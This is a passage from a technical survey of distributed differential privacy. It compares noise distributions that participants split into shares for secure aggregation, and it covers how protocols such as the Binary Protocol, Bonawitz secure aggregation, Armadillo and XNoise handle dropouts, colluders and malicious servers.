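Near zero, g(x)² behaves like x^(2k−2), so the integral is finite only if k is greater than 1/2. When half or more of the shares are missing, the density is infinite at zero and finite everywhere else. Suppose the true count is 400 and the adversary is trying to tell whether it is 400 or 399. As the published number approaches 400, the likelihood ratio in favour of 400 grows without limit, so no finite epsilon can bound it when delta is zero.

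The table gives the epsilon for a count when the designer has divided a total variance of 100 among all 1,000 participants. The values for discrete Laplace noise, which takes only whole-number values, come from an exact formula that Harrison and Manurangsi prove.

| Honest survivors | Gaussian (delta 0.00001) | Laplace from gamma shares (delta 0) | Discrete Laplace (delta 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
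| 900 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 700 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.50 | no finite value | 0.68 |

With 700 honest survivors, gamma shares give an epsilon four times as large as planned, while Gaussian shares give one only about 20% larger than planned. With 500 survivors, the epsilon for gamma shares is infinite unless a small delta is allowed. A delta of 0.00001 brings it down to about 1.7, which is still not good.

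### Repairing Laplace noise

Under the n − t − s rule, everyone uses shape 1/700 instead of 1/1,000, so any 700 honest survivors have a total shape of 1 and their noise is exactly Laplace. If 800 remain, the total shape is 800/700. Their combined noise is equivalent to Laplace noise plus independent noise from two more gamma variables of shape 1/7. The Laplace part alone meets the target, and adding independent noise can't make the result more revealing. The planned epsilon therefore holds for every h from 700 up, even though the total is exactly Laplace only at 700.

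If nobody fails, the total variance is 143, the same as with Gaussian shares. Surplus Gaussian noise adds some privacy by lowering epsilon from 0.34 to 0.28, but Harrison and Manurangsi prove that surplus discrete Laplace noise doesn't lower epsilon. The chance of very large noise values still falls at the same exponential rate, which determines epsilon.

Secure aggregation also has to round values before masking them, which is a problem for gamma shares. When the shape is 1/700, half of all draws are smaller than 10^−200, so nearly every share rounds to zero, and the sum no longer has the distribution the proof requires. Participants can avoid this by drawing whole numbers from the start.

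Discrete Laplace noise takes the value x with probability proportional to e^(−a|x|), and for a count its epsilon is a. Its shares are differences between two negative binomial numbers with shape 1/d. (With a whole-number shape r, a negative binomial number counts the failures before the r-th success in repeated trials, and the formula extends to fractions.) The repair works in the same way, because these shapes also add up. If the designer has still allowed for too few failures and the remaining shape k is below 1, Harrison and Manurangsi give a simple upper limit:

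ε ≤ aΔ + ln(Δ/k).

Even if only a tenth of the required shares remain, epsilon in the running example is at most 2.4. The infinite peak can't occur with whole numbers, because no single value can have a probability above 1.

The noise is spread very unevenly, however. With d = 700, more than 99% of participants draw zero, and about six of the 1,000 supply all the noise. In nearly 2% of releases, none of the 700 honest survivors adds any. The guarantee allows for this, since the total noise is zero about 7% of the time and the adversary can't tell when that happens. But the guarantee holds only if participants drop out for reasons unrelated to their noise. If a software bug crashed every phone that drew nonzero noise, only about six participants would drop out, but all the noise would be lost, and the privacy protection with it.

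### Laplace noise from squared Gaussians

Rastogi and Nath build Laplace noise in another way. If Y₁ to Y₄ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and the same variance, then

Y₁² + Y₂² − Y₃² − Y₄²

is Laplace noise. The participants produce each Y by adding Gaussian shares, and the server computes the squares on encrypted values. When people drop out, every Y is still Gaussian, so the result is still Laplace, with its scale multiplied by h/d. In the table's setting, the loss of 500 participants would double epsilon from 0.14 to 0.28, which is much better than gamma shares manage. Collusion is harder to analyse, because squaring mixes the noise that the adversary knows with the noise it doesn't.

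This robustness adds excess noise when nobody fails. The surplus multiplies the variance of each Y by 1.43. Because each Y is squared, the standard deviation of the Laplace noise also grows by a factor of 1.43, which gives the count a standard deviation of 14.3 instead of 11.95. Computing the encrypted squares also takes an extra exchange with every participant.

Implementers should derive the share size themselves, because Rastogi and Nath's description of the scheme contains an error. It divides the standard deviation of each Gaussian by the number of honest users, but the correct divisor is the square root of that number, since the variances of the shares add. With 700 honest users, the printed rule would make the Laplace scale 700 times too small.

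### Noise for large epsilons

For sums in which one person can change the result by more than 1, Laplace noise is wasteful when epsilon is large. Harrison and Manurangsi construct an alternative, multi-scale discrete Laplace noise, which is the sum

X₁ + 2X₂ + 3X₃ + … + ΔX_Δ,

where the X's are independent discrete Laplace variables, each with a = ε. To see why it works, suppose one person's data change the sum by 3. The term 3X₃ moves in steps of 3, so it can hide that change by itself, and the other terms only add independent noise.

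If each participant contributes a number from 0 to 10 and epsilon is 8, ordinary discrete Laplace noise has a variance of about 3, and the multi-scale version about 0.26. At an epsilon of 1, discrete Laplace noise has the lower variance, although Harrison and Manurangsi have a more general version of the multi-scale noise for intermediate cases. As epsilon grows, the multi-scale variance approaches the minimum possible for any added noise, so distributing the noise loses no accuracy in that limit. Participants can split each X into negative binomial shares, and the n − t − s repair applies to every term. A direct implementation needs 2Δ random draws per person, but most of them are zero, and Harrison and Manurangsi give a faster method that skips these.

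### Diluted geometric noise

A simpler idea is to have only a few participants each add a full noise term, instead of having everyone add a share. In *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data* (2011), Shi, Chan and colleagues have each participant add a full discrete Laplace term with a small probability β and otherwise add nothing. They call the full term symmetric geometric noise, and the version that is usually zero is known as diluted geometric noise.

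One full term from an honest survivor is enough to protect everyone, and further terms can't hurt. The guarantee fails only if no honest survivor adds a term. With h honest survivors, the probability of this is

(1 − β)^h ≤ e^(−βh).

Setting the right-hand side equal to delta gives

β = ln(1/δ) / h.

In the running example, the designer plans for h = 700 honest survivors. With δ set to one in a million, ln(1/δ) is 13.8 and β is about 0.02. On average, about 14 of the 700 add a noise term. If nobody fails, about 20 of the 1,000 participants do.

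Those extra terms make the result much less accurate. Each has a variance of 100, so the total has a variance of nearly 2,000 and a standard deviation of 44, almost four times that of discrete Laplace noise made from negative binomial shares. The design needs only one term, but the expected number has to be 14 to make getting at least one almost certain. A smaller delta reduces accuracy further, but only slowly.

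When more people fail than planned, epsilon stays the same and delta rises. With 500 honest survivors instead of 700, the chance that nobody adds a term rises from about one in a million to about one in 20,000. For a count, delta overstates the harm. The total noise is often zero even when several people add terms, so the rare case where nobody does barely changes the odds of any output. With the planned 700 survivors, a direct calculation gives a delta of zero and an epsilon only about 0.0001 higher.

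The proof assumes that the adversary chooses its colluders without knowing who drew a full term. *Privacy-Preserving Stream Aggregation with Fault Tolerance* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2012), which uses diluted noise in a tree-shaped protocol, states this assumption explicitly. An adversary who could find and bribe the 20 people with noise would remove all of it.

### Discrete Gaussian shares

Discrete Gaussian noise takes the whole number x with probability proportional to e^(−x²/(2σ²)). Kairouz and colleagues used it for distributed noise in 2021, and Sedimo and colleagues use it for their census-style queries. It resembles rounded Gaussian noise, but its shares don't add up to exactly the same kind of noise. *Skellam Mixture Mechanism* (2022) gives the standard bound on the difference for n shares, each with parameter σ²:

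τ = 10 · Σ exp(−2π²σ² · k/(k+1)), summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

The privacy analysis has to account for τ in addition to the loss from an exact discrete Gaussian. τ is a sum whose terms are tiny when each share has a σ² of 1 or more, but they grow quickly as the shares get smaller. Having many participants increases τ both because each share is small and because the sum has many terms.

In the running example, each share has a σ² of 1/7. For 700 shares, τ is about 430, which makes the guarantee worthless. The participants can fix this by multiplying their answers by 3 before adding noise. A yes then counts as 3, and the server divides the total by 3 at the end. Keeping the noise the same relative to the answers raises each share's σ² ninefold to 9/7, and τ drops to about 0.00003. The numbers they send become slightly longer. Sedimo and colleagues include a scaling factor of this kind in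 their protocol.

τ is only a bound, so a large τ doesn't prove that the privacy loss is large. Capano and colleagues cite a case with 10,000 participants and a share standard deviation of 0.5 in which the proven bound on privacy loss is a million times larger for discrete Gaussian noise than for Skellam noise. The real losses probably differ far less.

When σ² is very small, though, the variance of a discrete Gaussian share is well below σ². With σ² = 1/7, a share is zero about 94% of the time, and its variance is 0.057 instead of 0.143. The 700 honest survivors would then supply a total variance of 40, when the design calls for 100. Multiplying the answers by 3 also removes this problem.

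Skellam noise avoids both difficulties because Skellam shares of any size add up to exactly Skellam noise. Capano and colleagues also report that discrete Gaussian noise can be up to 40% slower to sample than Skellam noise, and that common machine-learning libraries lack an efficient discrete Gaussian sampler. Discrete Gaussian shares remain a reasonable choice when a few organisations each add a large amount of noise.

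### Surplus noise and running cost

Goryczka and Xiong (2015), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Multiparty Secure Additions with Differential Privacy*, implemented several of these options on a real distributed system. They compared Laplace noise made either from gamma variables or from Gaussians, geometric noise, and the diluted versions. They looked at running time and surplus noise, which they call redundant noise, and judged a scheme of their own the most efficient.

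In that scheme, every participant draws an ordinary Laplace value, and one shared random factor shrinks all the values. The factor comes from a beta distribution, chosen so that the shrunken values add up to Laplace noise. Drawing a Laplace value takes less computation than drawing a gamma variable with a tiny shape parameter, and the surplus is no larger than with gamma shares.

The shared factor is a weak point under collusion. If participants shrink their own noise, they all have to know the factor, and a single colluder can reveal it. The noise is Laplace only to someone who doesn't know the factor. In about one release in ten, the factor is so small that the noise variance is less than a tenth of its intended average, and an adversary who knows the factor can identify those releases. Negative binomial shares need no common secret, so they are safer when participants may collude, even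 if they take a little longer to draw.

When participants draw their own noise, accuracy and behaviour under unexpected failures usually matter more than running time in choosing between the remaining options. Capano and colleagues found that local Gaussian sampling increased the running time of federated learning by only about 2%.

The final table compares the options for a count with 1,000 participants, a full noise variance of 100 and d = 700. The diluted version uses a delta of one in a million.

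| Noise | What each participant adds | What remains if h falls below d | Standard deviation if nobody fails | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian with variance 100/d | Gaussian with variance 100h/d | 11.95 | Many statistics or model training, where the protocol can handle fractions |
| Skellam | Difference of two Poisson numbers with mean 50/d | Skellam with variance 100h/d | 11.95 | Many statistics or model training with whole-number secure aggregation |
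| Discrete Gaussian | Discrete Gaussian with σ² = 100/d, after scaling | Nearly discrete Gaussian if shares are large | 11.95 | A few organisations with large shares |
| Laplace from gamma variables | Difference of two gamma variables of shape 1/d | Sharply peaked noise, with no pure guarantee at h ≤ d/2 | 11.95 | One statistic from a few organisations, with precise arithmetic |
| Discrete Laplace | Difference of two negative binomial numbers of shape 1/d | Peaked noise, with epsilon at most aΔ + ln(Δd/h) | 11.95 | A single count or a handful of counts |
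| Laplace from squared Gaussians | Shares of four Gaussians | Laplace with its scale multiplied by h/d, for dropouts only | 14.3 | One statistic, when dropouts are hard to predict and extra messages are cheap |
| Diluted geometric | A full discrete Laplace term with probability 0.02 | The same epsilon with a larger delta | 44 | Simple devices, when accuracy matters little |

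## Recovering the total when some participants are missing

A participant who drops out removes a share of the noise and, in many protocols, also makes the total unreadable. The server then has to recover the total before anyone can check whether it contains enough noise.

### Keys that sum to zero

Two early schemes, by Rastogi and Nath and by Shi and colleagues, worked only if everybody answered. In Shi and colleagues' version, a trusted dealer gives each user i a secret random number rᵢ and gives the server another one, r, chosen so that

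r + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = 0.

Each user adds noise to their value and encrypts the result using their secret number. When the server combines all n messages with its own number, the secrets cancel and the noisy total remains.

If user 5 sends nothing, the other users' secrets add up to −r₅ instead of zero. The server doesn't know r₅, which could be any number in the range, so it can't learn anything about the total from the other users' messages. The dealer can't reveal r₅, because users keep the same secrets from one round to the next and the server could then decrypt user 5's messages from other rounds.

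This is a serious weakness for smart metering, one of the uses Chan and colleagues had in mind. A grid operator may want a neighbourhood's electricity consumption every 15 minutes, and sooner or later some meter will fail. With local noise, the server can still add up whichever noisy values arrive, but the total is much less accurate. Chan and colleagues looked for a method that would tolerate failures and be more accurate than local noise.

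### A tree of smaller totals

Their Binary Protocol runs Shi and colleagues' scheme on many overlapping groups at once. It arranges the users in a line and groups neighbours into pairs, neighbouring pairs into fours, and so on up to the whole line, which gives a binary tree. Each group in the tree, called a block, has its own set of keys that sum to zero. Eight users give 15 blocks, counting each single user as a block.

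| Block size | Blocks | Unreadable if user 5 is missing | Used for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1–8 | 1–8 | none |
| 4 | 1–4, 5–8 | 5–8 | 1–4 |
| 2 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| 1 | each user alone | 5 | 6 |

Every user belongs to one block of each size. User 6, for example, sends four encrypted values, one each for blocks 6, 5–6, 5–8 and 1–8, with fresh noise added to each. If everyone responds, the server decrypts the total for block 1–8. If user 5 is missing, it adds the totals for blocks 1–4, 6 and 7–8, which count each of the seven remaining users once. Users send all their values at once and never communicate with each other, and nobody has to know in advance who will drop out.

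When κ users are missing, the line splits into at most κ + 1 stretches, and the server can cover each stretch with at most 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 blocks.

The server can decrypt a block only if all its members responded, so every block it uses contains all the noise its members were supposed to add. Dropouts therefore never leave the published total with too little noise, though colluders can still subtract the noise they added.

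### Why each block gets only part of the privacy budget

The server can decrypt every complete block, including the ones it doesn't need. When all eight users respond, it can read 15 noisy totals, and user 5's answer affects four of them. Each of the four gives some evidence about that answer, and the epsilons of several releases about the same person add up. To keep the overall promise, Chan and colleagues divide epsilon and delta by the number of levels in the tree:

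ε₀ = ε/K and δ₀ = δ/K, with K = ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1.

The tree has K levels, where K is 4 for eight users and 14 for 10,000. The size of a noise term is inversely proportional to epsilon, so splitting epsilon evenly across 14 levels makes each term 14 times as large as it would be with the full epsilon.

The noise is diluted geometric noise. In a block with |B| members, each user adds a full term with probability

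β = min(1, ln(1/δ₀) / (γ|B|)),

where γ is the fraction of users who don't collude. In a large block only a few members add a term, while in a very small one everybody does.

With κ missing users, the error is then, with probability at least 1 − η, at most of the order of

(log n / ε) · √(log n · (κ + 1) · log(1/η) · log((log n)/δ) / γ).

One factor of log n comes from dividing epsilon among the levels. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. This gives a factor of √(log n) for the blocks in each stretch and √(κ + 1) for the stretches. If half the users collude, γ is 0.5 and the bound rises by about 40%. The bound holds only when n is large enough.

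The proof assumes that each user stays honest with probability γ, independently of other users and of the protocol's randomness, so it does not cover an adversary who recruits users because they drew noise.

Chan and colleagues simulated about 10,000 users with an epsilon of 0.5, a delta of 0.05 and no failures, and found that the error stayed below 500 more than 99% of the time. They estimate that a user needs 8 to 9 milliseconds for the 14 encryptions. The server finds the total by trying possible values, which takes about 1.5 seconds.

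The tree also works when users join or leave. When the number of users passes a power of two, the dealer issues one new key to each existing user and a full set of keys to each new one. A user who leaves for good counts as missing until the dealer sets up the system again.

### How large the error becomes when users fail

The simulation leaves out failures, although handling them is the purpose of the protocol. Grining, Klonowski and Syga (2016), in *Practical Fault-Tolerant Data Aggregation*, filled that gap. They assumed that the missing users sit at random places in the line, derived a formula for the expected number of noise terms in the total, and from it calculated the expected error. With the same epsilon of 0.5 and delta of 0.05, they proved these lower bounds:

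| Users | Missing users | Expected error, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,024 | log₂ n | 0.15n | 154 for 1,024 users with 10 missing |
| 64 to 4,096 | n/64 | 0.12n | 490 for 4,096 users with 64 missing |

The true count can't exceed n, so an error of this size makes many results useless. Grining and colleagues evaluated their exact formulas numerically and found even larger errors, above 0.2n throughout the range in the second row.

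The tree can also have a larger error than local noise. For 1,024 users with 10 missing, adding up the tree's noise block by block gives an expected error of about 370. Local noise, where every user adds a full noise term to a single readable message, would give about 70 at the same epsilon. The tree does worse because its 11 levels make every term 11 times as large, and because scattered failures force the server to use many small blocks in which most members add a term. The tree has the smaller error in larger populations, but its advantage grows slowly. With about a million users and only 20 missing, its typical error is still about four fifths of that of local noise. These figures are consistent with Chan and colleagues' bound, which describes how the error grows but leaves out the constants.

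The calculation depends on the failures being scattered. If a power cut stops ten consecutively numbered meters in one street from reporting, they leave a single gap in the line and at most two stretches to cover. A designer who knows which devices tend to fail together should therefore give them consecutive numbers.

Grining and colleagues also reject the delta of 0.05 as far too weak, because it would permit a procedure that picks one person in 20 and publishes everything about them. They want delta to be well below 1/n, which is about 0.001 for 1,024 users. When nobody in a block adds noise, the Binary Protocol reveals that block's exact count to the server, but it doesn't publish anyone's record. The objection still applies, because it concerns what the guarantee permits. A stricter delta reduces accuracy, however. Lowering it from 0.05 to one in a million triples the expected number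 of noise terms in the block of all 1,024 users and raises the error when no one drops out by about 70%.

### Trusting some neighbours

Grining and colleagues propose a protocol, PAALEC, in which each user exchanges messages with some of the other users, called neighbours. In every round, each user draws a fresh random number for each neighbour and sends it over a private channel. The user then adds the numbers they received to their own answer, subtracts the numbers they sent and, with a small probability, adds a noise term. They encrypt the result and send it to a local collecting point, which adds up the values it receives and passes on an encrypted subtotal. Across the whole network, every random number is added once and subtracted once, so the total contains only the answers and the noise.

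A meter that is already broken when the round begins exchanges no numbers, so its absence leaves nothing to cancel. And because there is one total instead of a tree of them, the noise can use the whole epsilon. If the design assumes that at least half the users are working and honest, about six users add a noise term when delta is 0.05. At an epsilon of 0.5 this gives an expected error of about 5, compared with 370 for the tree. (The error bound printed in the paper leaves out epsilon, so it understates the error when epsilon is small.)

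This method requires trust, because if all of someone's neighbours collude with the collecting points and the server, they can subtract every random number and read that person's value, which usually contains no noise. Grining and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for electricity meters because neighbours know each other's habits anyway. That is plausible for whether someone was home last night, but less convincing for a record of consumption every 15 minutes over several years.

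The links between honest users must also join them all into one group. If colluders and failures split the honest users into separate groups, the adversary learns a total for each group, and each group needs its own noise. Grining and colleagues prove that random links with an average of 8 log n neighbours keep the honest users connected with probability at least 1 − 1/n, even if half of all users fail or collude. For 1,000 users, that means about 55 neighbours each (using the natural logarithm), which is more people than most users could trust.

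PAALEC also has no step for handling a user who exchanges random numbers and fails before sending the result. Those numbers stay in the total and ruin it, just as a missing key does in the older schemes.

### Removing the masks of someone who left

Ács and Castelluccia's 2011 smart-metering scheme already included a recovery step for missing participants. As Bonawitz and colleagues describe it, the meters use masks that cancel in pairs, and each meter also adds a mask of its own. The server announces which meters are missing. Each remaining meter replies with the sum of its own mask and the masks it shared with the missing meters, and the server subtracts these replies to recover the total. But if another meter fails before it replies, the protocol can't continue. Repeating the step could reveal the remaining meters' own masks and, through them, their data. The reply is also almost as large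 as the original message, which makes further failures during recovery more likely.

Each survivor could instead send the seeds of its shared masks, which are the short secrets it uses to generate them. This would make the replies smaller but wouldn't remove the problem. If someone fails before replying, the server needs that person's masks too and must start another round of recovery. In the worst case, there are as many rounds as participants.

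Bonawitz and colleagues solved this problem in 2017 with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that any k of them are enough to recover it and fewer reveal nothing about it. One way to do this is to hide the secret in a curve and give each person a point on it. Any k points determine the curve, but k − 1 points fit every possible secret equally well. Before sending any data, each participant splits the private key used to generate their shared masks and distributes the pieces among all the others. If someone drops out, the server can recover their key with pieces from any k of the remaining participants.

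Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe use arithmetic that wraps around after 99. They agree on masks, but Chloe then drops out. Ana sends 20 and Ben sends 78, so the server gets 98 instead of the true sum of 1. Ana and Ben send their pieces of Chloe's key, and the server uses them to compute the masks she shared, 82 with Ana and 15 with Ben. It subtracts the masks' total, 97, from 98 and gets 1.

But Chloe may only have been slow. If her message, 4, arrives a moment later, the server can add back the 82 and 15 that she subtracted to get 101, which it reads as 1, revealing that she answered yes. A malicious server could also receive her message on time, claim that she was missing and ask for the pieces of her key.

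The protocol therefore gives everyone an additional private mask, which no other message cancels. If Chloe's is 60, she sends 64 instead of 4. Even if the server knows all her shared masks, it can only reduce her message to 61, which could be a yes with a private mask of 60 or a no with a private mask of 61. Each participant also splits the seed of their private mask among the others.

At the end, the server has to choose, for each participant, which of the two kinds of mask to remove:

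| Status of the participant | Pieces the others send | What the server can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped out before sending data | Pieces of the private key | The shared masks left over in other people's messages |
| Sent data | Pieces of the private mask's seed | The private mask in that person's message |

Honest participants never send both kinds of piece for the same person, because a server with both could remove all the masks from that person's message and read the value. A malicious server could try to get both by telling some participants that Chloe left and others that she stayed. To prevent this, the participants sign the list of those who remain and check each other's signatures before they send any pieces.

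A larger k makes it harder for colluders to collect enough pieces, but it also requires more participants to stay until the end. Against a malicious server, the number of colluders t must be below 2k − n, and at least k participants must stay until the end. In the running example, with 100 colluders and 200 dropouts among 1,000 people, k can be anything from 551 to 800. With k at 667, the protocol can withstand up to 333 colluders and, separately, up to 333 dropouts.

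Recovery is slow for the server when each participant sends many numbers. With 1,000 participants sending 100,000 numbers each, the prototype's server needed 5 seconds of computation if nobody dropped out, 181 seconds if 10% did and 414 seconds if 30% did. The server has to regenerate the mask that each dropout shared with each survivor, which means 160,000 masks for 200 dropouts and 800 survivors. This work is trivial if each participant sends only a single count, and the participants' computing time hardly changes with the number of dropouts.

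### A current protocol: Armadillo

*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) avoids shared masks. Each participant encrypts their data with a fresh key, using a scheme in which adding encrypted messages also adds their keys. The server adds the messages it received and then needs only the sum of the matching keys to decrypt the total. To provide that sum, each participant splits their key among the members of a committee drawn from the wider population. Each member adds up the pieces from the participants whose messages were included, and the server rebuilds the summed key from these totals. If a participant never sends a message, the server leaves them out and has no mask to rebuild. If a committee member disappears, the server can still rebuild the summed key from the other members' totals.

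The protocol takes three rounds, and only the first involves all the participants. Having few rounds matters because people can drop out in any of them. A protocol with 20 rounds that loses 1% of its participants in each has lost about a fifth by the end. In simulations with 1,000 participants, 10% of whom dropped out overall, Ma and colleagues found that the protocol took 37 to 55 seconds to compute each total. An earlier protocol with comparable protection against disruptive participants needed 9 to 13 rounds and at least 203 seconds.

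Armadillo's stated limit is that dropouts and colluders together make up less than a third of the participants, and less than a third of the committee. The running example, at 30%, just meets it. The committee also has to satisfy a more exact condition. Let C be its size, θ the fraction who collude and φ the fraction who drop out. Each key consists of 256 numbers, which a participant hides together in one curve of degree d. The degree has to satisfy

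Cθ + 255 < d < C(1 − φ − 2θ).

The degree d must be high enough that the colluders' pieces reveal nothing about the key, but low enough that the remaining correct pieces determine the curve. Colluders count twice on the right-hand side because they can send false pieces, and correcting a false piece takes more information than filling in a missing one.

If at most 5% of participants drop out and at most 5% collude, a committee of 512 with d = 331 meets the condition except with a probability of 2^−52. With 10% dropouts and 10% colluders, Ma and colleagues use 832 members. In the running example, with 20% dropouts and 10% colluders, a committee of 512 would need d to lie between 306.2 and 307.2. A committee with slightly more colluders than average would then fail the condition, so the designers would need a much larger committee.

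Malicious participants can distort Armadillo's total only by lying about their own data within a permitted range, which must be wide enough to fit the noise as well. Privacy depends on the server being honest but curious, because a malicious server could abuse the procedure committee members use to report faulty pieces and obtain part of an honest participant's key.

### Recovering the sum does not recover the noise

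Both protocols give the server the exact sum of the values that the survivors sent, which is a different thing from a sum with enough noise in it. If 200 people drop out of the running example and nobody's share was enlarged, the server can remove every leftover mask without error, and the noise variance is still only 80. The leftover masks were sitting in the survivors' messages, where the server could subtract them. The missing noise was in messages that never arrived. (Armadillo's encryption adds random errors of its own, but decryption rounds them away, so they don't help.)

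Splitting the noise among the others, as participants do with their keys, wouldn't fix this, because the server would learn the noise by rebuilding it and the noise would then protect nobody. Either the replacement noise has to come from someone whose noise the server can't see, or each participant's noise has to be large enough from the start to allow for dropouts. Bonawitz and colleagues treat privacy noise as a separate addition to their protocol and leave a detailed study of the combination to later work.

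The recovery threshold k can prevent the server from unmasking a total with too little noise. Suppose each noise share has a variance of 100/700, so that 700 honest survivors provide the target variance of 100. Any total the server can unmask includes the values of at least k − t honest participants. If k is 551, a malicious server can falsely declare people missing until only 451 honest shares remain, with a total variance of about 64. If k is 800, at least 700 honest shares remain, and the variance is at least 100. Both thresholds keep individual messages secret, but only k = 800 also guarantees enough noise. However, with k = 800 the server gets no total if fewer than 800 people finish.

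Armadillo's committee members also refuse to continue when too few messages arrive, but their limit is n(1 − φ − θ), or 700 messages in the running example. If 300 honest people drop out and all 100 colluders stay, the protocol meets this limit with only 600 honest shares, whose total variance is 86. Raising the limit to 800 would prevent this, but after 200 honest dropouts a single colluder could block the release by staying away. Designers can instead keep the limit at 700 and size the shares for 600 honest survivors, with a variance of 0.167 each. This raises the standard deviation of the count from 11.95 to 12.9 when nobody fails.

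## Correcting the noise once the dropouts are known

Larger noise shares protect people when many participants drop out, but they leave extra noise in the total when few do. Suppose the designer in the running example allows for 200 dropouts and no colluders. Each share then has a variance of 100/800 = 0.125. If only 50 people drop out, the other 950 contribute a total variance of 118.75, which is 18.75 more than the required 100.

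By this time the server knows whose messages arrived, so the noise can be adjusted to the actual number of dropouts. The server can add noise if there is too little, or the survivors can either replace their noise with the right amount or help the server subtract the surplus.

### Letting the server add the missing noise

If the server tops up the noise, no participant has to add a larger share. When 1,000 people are each meant to add noise with a variance of 0.1 and 200 of them drop out, the noise in the total has a variance of 80 instead of 100. The server draws one more noise value with a variance of 20, adds it to the total and publishes the result. Participants then have exactly the promised protection against people who see only the published result.

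The server saw the total before the top-up, so against the server the variance is still 80, and by Balle and Wang's exact condition epsilon is nearly 0.39 instead of 0.34. The same figures apply to anyone who steals or subpoenas the server's records. *Dordis*, a paper by Jiang, Wang and Chen on training models with unreliable devices, traces this repair to Kairouz and colleagues and rejects it because the server may be part of the adversary. A malicious server could also leave out the extra noise without telling anyone.

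The top-up therefore suits organisations that trust their own server and worry only about readers of the published figure. Even then, the server gets less information than it would with central noise, because it receives only a noisy total.

### Having survivors replace their noise

Baek, Kim and colleagues (2021) observed in *Enhancing Differential Privacy for Federated Learning at Scale* that dropouts make federated learning use up its privacy budget faster than planned. They proposed adjusting the noise to the dropout rate. In tests training image classifiers over a simulated network, they reported much better guarantees than existing methods gave.

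*Dordis* describes a method in which every participant starts with more noise than the total is likely to need. Once the dropouts are known, each survivor works out how much noise it should have added, draws a new value of that size, and sends the server the new value minus the old one. The server adds these differences to the total, which replaces the old noise with the new. In the running example, the variance of each survivor's noise would fall from 0.125 to 100/950, or about 0.105. Survivors must send only the difference, because a server that had the old noise values could subtract them and read the exact count.

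Participants also weaken privacy if they draw the new value independently of the old one. The server then has two totals of the same count, with independent noise of variance 118.75 in one and 100 in the other. A weighted average of the two has a variance of only 54, which raises epsilon by about 40%, from 0.34 to 0.475.

The safe method is to split the old noise into a part to keep and a part to give up, in such a way that the two parts are independent. Suppose a participant added Gaussian noise z with variance v and now needs only a variance of w. It keeps

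(w/v) · z + fresh Gaussian noise with variance w(1 − w/v),

and sends this value minus z. With Skellam noise, the participant goes through both of its Poisson counts and keeps each unit with probability w/v. The units it keeps and the units it gives up are then independent Poisson counts.

The correction for a single count is one small number per person, but for a trained model it is as long as the noise itself, with one value for every parameter. A survivor may also disappear before sending its correction. Its surplus noise then stays in the total, which makes the result somewhat less accurate but does not weaken privacy.

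### Removing the surplus in pieces

XNoise, the repair that Jiang, Wang and Chen propose, avoids the long corrections by generating noise from seeds, as secure aggregation does with masks. A participant can then disclose millions of noise values by sending a 32-byte seed.

However, a participant cannot find a seed for a correction after the event. It has to prepare every piece of noise that it might later give up, before it knows how many people will drop out. In XNoise, each participant adds the usual enlarged share, with variance σ²/(n − s), but builds it from s + 1 independent components. Component 0 has variance

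σ²/n,

and component j, for j from 1 to s, has variance

σ² / ((n − j + 1)(n − j)).

The second expression equals σ²/(n − j) − σ²/(n − j + 1), which is the extra noise variance each remaining participant must supply when the number of dropouts rises from j − 1 to j. The variances of components 0 to m therefore add up to σ²/(n − m), which is what each remaining participant should contribute if m participants have dropped out.

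If m people drop out, each survivor sends the server the seeds of components m + 1 through s. The server regenerates those components and subtracts them from the total. The remaining noise from each of the n − m survivors has variance σ²/(n − m), so the noise in the total has variance σ².

The paper's example has four participants, a target noise variance of 1 and up to two dropouts. Each participant adds noise with variance 1/2, made up of components with variances 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6.

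| Dropouts | Survivors | Each survivor keeps | Each survivor gives up | Variance left in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/12 + 1/6 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 | 1/6 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/2 | nothing | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

In the running example, each person has 201 components. Component 0 has a variance of 0.1, and the other 200 have variances between 0.0001 and 0.00016. If 50 people drop out, each of the 950 survivors discloses 150 seeds. The server subtracts 142,500 components with a combined variance of 18.75, reducing the total variance from 118.75 to 100. The standard deviation of the count falls from 10.9 to 10.

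The server learns nothing about the remaining noise from the components it removes, because each participant draws all its components independently.

The method needs noise that stays in the same family when participants add or remove components. Gaussian and Skellam noise work, and Jiang, Wang and Chen use Skellam noise in their software. Discrete Gaussian noise is a poor choice because its shares already cause problems when they are small, and these components are much smaller. The same arithmetic works for the negative binomial shares of discrete Laplace noise if the designer splits their shape parameter instead of the variance. The noise remaining after the removal is then exactly discrete Laplace.

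XNoise can only remove noise, so if more than s people drop out, the total falls short of the target even though the survivors keep all their noise components.

### When a survivor disappears during the removal

A phone may send its masked value and then lose its connection before disclosing its seeds. The server would then have to leave that phone's surplus noise in the total.

XNoise guards against this with the secret sharing that Bonawitz and colleagues use to recover masks. Before anyone sends data, each participant splits each of the seeds for components 1 to s into shares and distributes them among the other participants, any k of whom can recover the seed. Participants never share the seed for component 0, because that component always stays in the total.

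After the server has collected the masked values, it announces who is still present. Each survivor sends the seeds that the removal rule requires, along with its pieces of the secrets that unmask the total. If some survivors fail to answer, the server runs one more round, in which the others send their pieces of the missing seeds. The server can finish the removal if at least k survivors answer; otherwise, the surplus noise from those who left stays in the total.

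Participants can reuse the encrypted channels and signatures already set up for secure aggregation. The extra work is splitting as many as s seeds per person, which becomes burdensome when both n and s are large.

### A server that understates the dropouts

The fewer people drop out, the more noise XNoise removes. A malicious server can exploit this by announcing fewer dropouts than there were. Suppose m people drop out and the server admits to only m′ of them. Each survivor then keeps a variance of σ²/(n − m′), and the total has a variance of

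σ² · (n − m) / (n − m′).

In the worst case, the full s participants drop out and the server announces that everyone is present. The remaining variance is then (1 − s/n) · σ², which is 80 in the running example, the same as if nobody had enlarged their share.

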